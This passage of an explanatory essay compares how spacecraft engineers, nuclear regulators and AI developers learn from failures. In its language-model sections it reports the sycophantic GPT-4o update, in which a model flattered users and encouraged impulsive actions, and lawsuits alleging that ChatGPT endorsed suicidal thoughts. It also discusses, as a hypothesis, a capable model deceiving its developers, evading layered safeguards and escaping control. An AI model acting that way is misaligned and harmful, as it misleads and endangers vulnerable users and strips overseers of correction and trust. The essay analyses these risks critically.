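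NASA survived the failure and learned from it. It sent copies or successors of the lost instruments to Mars on later probes, starting with Mars Global Surveyor, which arrived in 1997. The exploration of Mars recovered, although the loss was permanent for the mission and for scientists who had spent years on it.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

One-off missions can succeed if engineers understand the physics well enough to predict what might fail, and if their tests closely resemble the mission. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched on 25 December 2021, depended heavily on both. It was too large to fit in its rocket fully open, so the telescope and its sunshield, which is the size of a tennis court, had to unfold in space. It now orbits the Sun about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, much too far away for astronauts to repair it as they did the Hubble telescope in 1993, when they corrected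 its blurred images.

A 2018 review counted 344 single points of failure, meaning parts or steps whose failure could ruin the mission. If they were independent and each worked 99% of the time, the chance that all 344 would work would be only 3%. If each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance would be 71%. For a 90% chance of all of them working, each would have to work about 99.97% of the time.

Engineers could not test a whole telescope often enough to measure reliability that high. They added backups where they could, such as second sets of electronics. They also folded and unfolded the real sunshield on the ground, supporting its weight to imitate weightlessness. A test in 2017 tore the shield, and screws and washers came loose during another in 2018. Engineers could fix these problems because the hardware was still in a factory in California. The mirrors and instruments also spent about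 100 days in a vacuum chamber at around −230°C.

No chamber could hold the complete telescope with its sunshield open, so engineers had to calculate the combined effects of cold, vacuum and weightlessness. They could trust the calculations because they knew the forces and materials well and had checked their models against tests of individual parts.

The unfolding took two weeks, and controllers could pause between steps. When switches failed to confirm that the sunshield's cover had rolled back, the controllers checked temperatures and movement sensors, concluded that the cover had opened, and continued. The telescope finished unfolding on 8 January 2022. It cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade later than NASA had first planned.

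### Apollo

In the Apollo programme, NASA made the first Moon landing less of a leap by testing most of its parts on earlier flights.

| Mission | Date | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | First flight of the Saturn V rocket, without a crew |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Lunar lander in Earth orbit, without a crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Second Saturn V flight, without a crew |
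| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Crew in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew in orbit around the Moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew flew the lander in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Crew flew the lander to about 15 kilometres above the Moon |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landing |

The uncrewed Surveyor probes had shown that the Moon's surface could bear a lander's weight. Apollo 11 still had to attempt the final descent and the launch from the Moon for the first time. The engine for leaving the Moon had no backup, so engineers made it as simple as possible. Its fuel and oxidiser ignited on contact, and it needed no pumps. It had also fired on three earlier flights.

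The Apollo 6 test flight revealed a fault that ground tests had missed. The rocket vibrated badly, two engines on the second stage stopped early and the third stage's engine failed to restart. Engineers found that a fuel pipe to the engine's igniter had broken. On the test stand, air had condensed on the cold pipe and damped its vibration, which could not happen in space. When they repeated the test in a vacuum, the pipes broke. NASA replaced the design and put a crew on the next Saturn V. Two test flights were too few to establish that the rocket was reliable, so the decision rested mainly on confidence that engineers had found the causes of the failures.

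Controllers also rehearsed. In a simulation shortly before Apollo 11, a computer alarm led them to abandon a landing they could safely have continued. They then listed which alarms were serious. When a similar alarm sounded during the real descent, they knew within seconds that the crew could continue.

Three astronauts died during the preparation, in January 1967, when their spacecraft caught fire in a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel, but the cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material. NASA then redesigned the hatch, removed much of that material and changed the cabin air used at launch.

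Starship may soon have to meet a similar standard. NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028, in either Starship or Blue Origin's lander, depending on which is safer and ready first, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026). SpaceX plans to land a Starship there without a crew first. By the zero-failure formula, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, so nearly all the evidence for the crew's safety will have to come from other flights, tests of individual parts and analysis.

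## Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors fall between a test rocket, which SpaceX can lose without hurting anyone, and a space probe that has only one chance to land. A severe accident can contaminate a region for decades, but the industry survived the severe accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. In 2025 the world's reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026).

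### Too few accidents to learn from

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to learn much from them. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Age Distribution*, the 417 reactors working in July 2026 had a combined age of about 13,900 years. Including closed reactors brings the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor in service for a year. There were three severe accidents in that time, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. At that rate, today's fleet would have one about every 16 years. If engineers halved the risk after each accident, they would wait about 32 years for the next one.

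Each lesson is also extremely expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radioactivity, but the official inquiry estimated its cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion. That estimate assumed that the owner could repair the reactor, but it never ran again.

Reactors also last a long time. About half the reactors in the IAEA's list are at least 40 years old, so they date from before or around the time of the Chernobyl accident. Waymo could correct the software in its whole fleet in 12 days, but nuclear engineers often have to fit improvements into concrete buildings from the 1970s.

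### Probabilistic risk assessment

Pumps, valves and generators fail far more often than reactors melt down. Probabilistic risk assessment uses data on these component failures to estimate how often a severe accident will happen. Analysts start with an event such as a leak, list the systems that should respond, and trace each combination of working and failed systems to its outcome. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all paths that end in core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and breaks down.

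Suppose a reactor springs a small leak once in 100 years, and its emergency pumps fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of core damage by this path is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000 per year. Now suppose operators misread their instruments in one leak out of 100 and switch the pumps off. The chance of core damage by that path is one in 10,000 per year, ten times as high. An engineer who saw both figures would work on training and instruments before buying better pumps.

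The first large assessment, the American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1974 (WASH-1400), put the risk of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now uses one in 10,000 as a benchmark for core damage, and builders of new reactors usually claim one in 100,000 or better. The table compares these rates with the world's record of three accidents, treating accidents as independent.

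| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record fits the NRC's benchmark reasonably well but would be very surprising if past reactors had been as safe as builders say new ones are. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between one in 2,300 and one in 32,000. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five, because three melted down at Fukushima, and including partial meltdowns at early plants would raise the number further. The average also combines very different designs. WASH-1400 studied American reactors, so Chernobyl is weak evidence of whether its estimate was right.

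The method has two well-known weaknesses. Analysts can only include accidents they have thought of, and they can easily treat failures that share a cause as independent. For example, a flood that reaches one of two backup generators will probably reach the other.

Even so, an assessment can show where a plant is weak before anyone gets hurt. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) contrasts this mature practice with AI, for which he proposes early and imperfect rules. But an assessment helps only if somebody uses it. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators, and could be just as damaging. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the NRC did not systematically use this finding when it reviewed designs.

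The commission added that, by the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That seems inconsistent with a one-in-20,000 risk of a core melting per reactor-year, which gives only a 2% chance in that time. The claim makes more sense if it refers to small leaks, most of which operators would bring under control.

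### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in one of its two reactors. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on their panel showed that the system had sent the signal to close it.

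Emergency pumps started automatically. But one water gauge showed a high level, and the operators feared the system was overfilling, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core boiled dry, and later inspections found that about half of it had melted. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

The plant retained nearly all the dangerous radioactive material. The presidential inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, gave one estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, which implies about a 50% chance of no extra deaths. It found that the main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress.

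Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

The supplier and the NRC both investigated. A senior engineer at the supplier wrote in a memo that at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable", and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and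 that the company had not told its customers.

The near miss at Davis-Besse was an almost ideal warning, because nobody was hurt, experts understood what had gone wrong, and they had more than a year to act. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) blames a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems without resolving them. The supplier, the plant's owner and the NRC shared responsibility for training and design. If a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic", and then no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence. The NRC also collected a lot of data on plant operations but had no system for finding patterns in it.

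The commission also blamed complacency. Nuclear plants had run for years without any evidence of harm to the public, and the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction. But a clean record over only about 400 reactor-years was poor evidence that they were safe enough, since by the zero-failure formula it could rule out only accident rates above about one in 130 per reactor-year.

### Chernobyl, Leningrad and Ignalina

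The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a design with two faults that made each other worse. The cooling water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and produce more heat and steam. This effect was especially strong when most of the control rods were out of the core.

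Control rods are supposed to slow the reaction, but these had graphite attached below the neutron-absorbing section. As a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

On 26 April 1986 the staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. They had trouble controlling the reactor and ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, with nearly all the control rods raised. At 1:23:40 they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the rods. Three seconds later the instruments signalled a runaway rise in power, and the reactor was soon destroyed. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that lowering the rods was probably decisive, though it is not certain what started the surge.

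About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities eventually moved about 350,000 people from their homes. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable. UN agencies estimated that the accident could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

Soviet engineers had seen both faults before. In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, wrecked a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. A government commission looked further and recommended studying whether the emergency shutdown was fast enough, and the country's leading nuclear institute wanted an additional, faster system. Chernobyl still had no such system in 1986, and its operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

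In late 1983, tests at two new reactors revealed the problem with the control rods. One was at Ignalina in Lithuania, and the other was the reactor at Chernobyl that exploded in 1986. The chief designer informed the other plants and recommended a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully, but nobody imposed it. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

Operators had a rule that the equivalent of at least 15 control rods should stay in the core. They thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread, and didn't know that breaking it made the reactor less stable. They also couldn't easily check whether they were complying, because the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator had been part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, so it was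 badly placed to insist on changes.

Secrecy also delayed the lesson after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers accepted most of this account, and Western nuclear spokesmen repeated it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In their 1992 report, the advisers shifted much of the blame to the design, after finding that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. They still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that even the revised account was wrong about the cooling water.

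### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site and knocked out most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Without enough cooling, three reactors melted down.

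TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of less than 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the calculation and asked for more research instead of building new defences. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. Another warning had come in 1999, when a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment.

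Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but Japanese officials attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, many of them among old and sick people, to the strain of evacuation and displacement. The response to an accident can therefore do more harm than the radiation, which makes it harder to decide how cautious to be.

### What changed after each accident

| Accident | Changes at the plants | Changes to institutions |
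| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | Better instruments; simulator training for accidents, including small leaks | American operators founded a body to set standards and share experience |
| Chernobyl | In RBMKs, more neutron absorbers, redesigned rods and extra emergency rods that act within 2.5 seconds | Operators worldwide founded an association to review one another's plants |
| Fukushima | Portable pumps and generators; stronger flood defences | Japan set up a new regulator outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power |

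In *Three Mile Island*, NRC historian J. Samuel Walker calls the 1979 accident the most important event in 50 years of American nuclear regulation. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the Kemeny Commission asked the industry to set its own standards of excellence and called for accredited training institutions. The commission also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but the government kept the commissioners.

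Shared reports of operating experience are probably the most useful of these changes, because they directly address the failure after Davis-Besse. Lessons still spread slowly between countries. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island about training, instruments and learning from earlier incidents. But after Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities announced their main technical remedies within six weeks. A later Soviet commission took this speed as a sign that the designers had already known about the faults and how to correct them.

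### The cost of caution

The power stations that reactors compete with also kill people. In a 2007 study in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power. If coal plants with that death rate had generated the world's nuclear electricity in 2025, they would have killed nearly 70,000 people, many times the UN agencies' estimate of deaths from Chernobyl. Nuclear power has also avoided 97.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions compared with coal since it began, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*.

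Critics conclude that strict safety rules have caused deaths by making nuclear power slower and more expensive to build. A regulator responsible only for reactor accidents has little reason to count deaths from coal smoke. Devanney points out in *TMI Lessons* that the NRC's inquiry into Three Mile Island called for weighing nuclear risks against those of other power sources but recommended nothing to bring this about. The Kemeny Commission left the comparison out.

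The comparison with coal is fair for past decades, when coal was often the alternative, but it exaggerates the harm done by caution where gas, wind or solar power would replace a reactor. It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown safety rules caused. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. More rules do not always improve safety, either. The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC's rules had become so complex that companies concentrated on complying with them instead of on safety.

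The critics' argument is strongest against requirements that add years to a project for a small reduction in risk. It is not an excuse for the failures that preceded these accidents. Babcock & Wilcox needed to send its customers a letter, and the Soviet authorities needed to enforce a limit on raised control rods. TEPCO could have moved some generators uphill or made their rooms watertight for far less than the accident cost.

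Accidents can also deprive people of the benefits that the critics want to protect. Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down within days of the Fukushima disaster and closed its last ones in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the German closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, mainly because coal plants ran more.

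## Language models: releasing early in order to learn

A language model is an AI model that learns to predict the next word in a text, and companies use such models to run chatbots. Developers of these models can learn from far more experience than nuclear engineers can. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, by spring 2025. OpenAI can also replace the model behind the chatbot in about a day. The company argues that releasing models early and learning from how people use them makes later, more powerful models safer.

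### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI made this argument in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person. On that view, people could learn little from models built before the jump about those built after it. Developers could only practise for the jump by treating each model with more caution than it seemed to need.

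OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that, if so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, because real use reveals risks that laboratory tests miss. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. For example, a school that has seen pupils hand in essays written by chatbots can change its exams before a much better model arrives.

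The argument has three main premises. Progress has to be gradual enough for people to learn from one model before a far more powerful one appears. The failures of current models have to resemble those of later models, or the lessons won't transfer. And people have to be able to correct the harm from each failure.

OpenAI itself has some reservations about iterative deployment. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits. It might then test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI decides when to make these exceptions.

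### GPT-2

OpenAI's example of its old approach is GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam.

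Over the next nine months, OpenAI released four versions of increasing size, measured in parameters, another name for weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delays gave the company time to study each version before releasing a larger one.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | What else OpenAI did or had learned |
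| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Withheld the three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Published sample texts from all four sizes; began sharing the two largest with research partners |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Had found no strong evidence of misuse |

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. The average rating was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version.

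OpenAI could have withdrawn its image generator DALL·E 2 at any stage, but each step of the GPT-2 release was permanent because the company published the weights. It kept control only of the larger versions it had not yet published. That approach depends on keeping the unreleased versions secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

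During the months of study, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's texts, but judged this too low to rely on alone. If 1% of articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human ones, only about 16% of the articles it flagged would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of article, the share would be 91%. OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need at least that accuracy.

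The evidence about misuse was weaker. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but saw no sign that they had the skill to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups with the most resources, are much harder to observe, so this reassuring result applies mainly to amateurs.

### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage helped to manage the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage made this accusation after he left. Brundage said that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said that none of OpenAI's caution in that release depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He conceded that, in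 hindsight, releasing the model all at once would probably have been fine, but he did not accept that it would have been responsible given what people knew in 2019.

OpenAI's statements from 2019 mostly support him. The company justified withholding the model by citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to release the largest one. But OpenAI's newer account also has some basis. In the original announcement, the company called the decision an experiment and said the field would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, so it was partly practising for later models. People could think this practice worthwhile without expecting a sudden jump.

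Brundage's larger worry was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was implying that people who urge caution must produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that otherwise the company should keep releasing. Critics of a new model could almost never meet that standard, because much of the evidence comes from releasing it. Requiring a developer to prove safety before release creates a similar problem, as it did with self-driving cars. A staged release lets both sides gather evidence, but it helps only if the developer is willing to stop when the evidence points to danger.

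Jack Clark worked on GPT-2 and later joined Anthropic, a competing AI company. Five years after the decision, he drew a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. OpenAI's early caution made outside researchers wait nine months for the full model, which seems a modest burden for a false alarm.

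### Mowshowitz's objections

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that releasing models has helped so far, given proper precautions. He doubts this will remain true because he expects some new models to bring sudden changes, after which existing safeguards stop working or no longer match the threats. He thinks this may already have happened several times, for example with GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

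Gradual improvement in a model can suddenly change how people use it. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has to get every step right.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Somewhere between 90% and 99%, many users would stop checking each step and let the model work alone. What they had learned while checking might then be much less useful. Mowshowitz considers removing the last necessary human check one of the most important changes ahead, and he expects competition to push companies towards it.

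Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's successive systems would be that small. SpaceX had a similar difficulty after its redesigns of Starship.

Mowshowitz also thinks safety methods are likely to fail just when failure becomes more dangerous, because greater capability can cause both the failure and the danger. If a weak model tried to deceive its developers, they would probably notice, and it could do little harm if they didn't. A far more capable model might succeed and then do a great deal of harm, and years of catching weak models would have given the developers false confidence.

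OpenAI's answer is several layers of protection. As with image filters, these add much less if they tend to miss the same things. Mowshowitz expects that a model that can evade one safeguard could evade most of the others. If a model's safety training fails, he suggests counting the four remaining safeguards as at most one. He accepts that layers help more against misuse and strange failures that the model isn't trying to hide.

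The remaining premise of his argument that is open to attack is that people can correct the harm. He argues that a company can experiment more boldly if it has not published the model's weights. If nobody can undo a deployment, being unsure whether the model is safe is a poor reason to deploy it. The same applies to a model capable of escaping its developer's control, because releasing it could be a critical try.

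Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI releases models mainly because it is good business, and that this happens to be good for safety at the moment. He would support iterative deployment only if companies also used early releases to work out when to stop. This seems his most useful objection, because it applies even if progress is gradual. OpenAI says it may restrict a future model, but in its 2025 argument it does not specify which observations would lead it to do so.

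### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users, and corrected the error the same month. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of what went wrong.

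To train a chatbot, OpenAI first shows the model examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery.

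Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, similarly combined to weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

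The company had several chances to notice before the launch.

| Check before launch | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

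OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release checks covered neither. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. When the experts had doubts but the users approved, OpenAI chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor test for this fault because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get. Flattered users have little reason to complain. Small trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a new version seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of including no such case. Among 500 million users, about 5,000 would be seriously harmed.

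OpenAI released the update and withdrew it in about five days. It began installing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised several changes to its release process:

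- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the user data look good.
- The release checks will include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testers' judgements will carry more weight.
- Some versions will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

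These measures address the causes that OpenAI identified, especially its decision to favour numbers over the experts' doubts. Their weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has followed them, under the same commercial pressure as before. The rollback only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its consumer app until 13 February 2026.

### Harm to vulnerable users

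OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the update was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A chatbot that agrees too readily is a minor annoyance to someone drafting an email, but it could be dangerous to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. Dozens of people and several governments have now filed lawsuits alleging such harm.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o. Coordination lets one court manage cases with common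 questions and does not mean that it has accepted the allegations.

The coordinated cases include one brought by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

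A later case raises doubts about how much the April rollback solved. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan to stop taking her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the claims are unproven and that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. The family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's rules for its models treated copyright as a firm limit but gave less authority to guidance on medical advice.

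Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months, and that OpenAI alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life. If these allegations are true, the danger extended beyond GPT-4o. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that his parents' lawyers announced two other suits at the same time, whose plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

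Some of the people at risk never used the chatbot. One suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had worsened his mental illness and encouraged him. OpenAI also faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

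Governments have also sued OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued the company on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, accusing OpenAI of not reporting the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. California has sued over an attack that OpenAI's experimental models carried out during testing.

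Chat logs can show what the model wrote, but proving that someone would otherwise have lived is much harder. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users, who die by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year. That would be 45,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 450 more deaths a year, and nobody could detect them in the total. It might also prevent some suicides, which lawsuits would not reveal.

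Although the numbers are uncertain, the question of who should bear the risk remains. OpenAI didn't actively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users didn't know they were trying out a new personality. A 15-year-old cannot reasonably accept such a risk on behalf of his family, and Soelberg's mother had no say in what ChatGPT told her son.

### Karnofsky's proposal for safety rules

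Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2024 that companies develop their safety rules the way they develop products, by publishing early versions and revising them. The rules he had in mind were "if-then commitments", in which a company names a dangerous ability to test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and says what protections it would add if a model had it. He discloses in the article that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to make such commitments, and that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

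Karnofsky argues that AI risk management could take decades to mature, as it did in other industries. He thinks the possibility of such a long wait makes it less attractive to delay AI development until then, as some people propose, or to delay regulation, as others do. Nobody can study accidents from AI systems that don't exist yet, and once those systems exist, the danger may already be serious. In the meantime, companies can test and correct an imperfect rule.

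He asks critics to worry less about early rules being vague and to look instead at how often companies revise them, and whether companies list the important open questions and eventually resolve them. In December 2024 he noted that companies had made few public revisions.

Not all of the revisions made the rules stricter. OpenAI had said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the change, and several praised the company for publishing its new framework voluntarily.

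Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

There is a serious argument for these exceptions. If a careful company stops while an equally capable but less careful one continues, the public may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the technology. But a pledge to stop is most needed when companies are competing. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, neither will pause. And if each will release a dangerous model once the other has, one reckless release can remove the restraint on both.

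Both companies made progress by Karnofsky's first measure, because they revised their rules. They even settled the open question of what to do if a competitor doesn't stop. But how often a company revises its rules is a poor measure on its own, because weakening a rule counts as much as strengthening it. A better test is whether the company explains what it learned about the danger or its safeguards that justifies the change.

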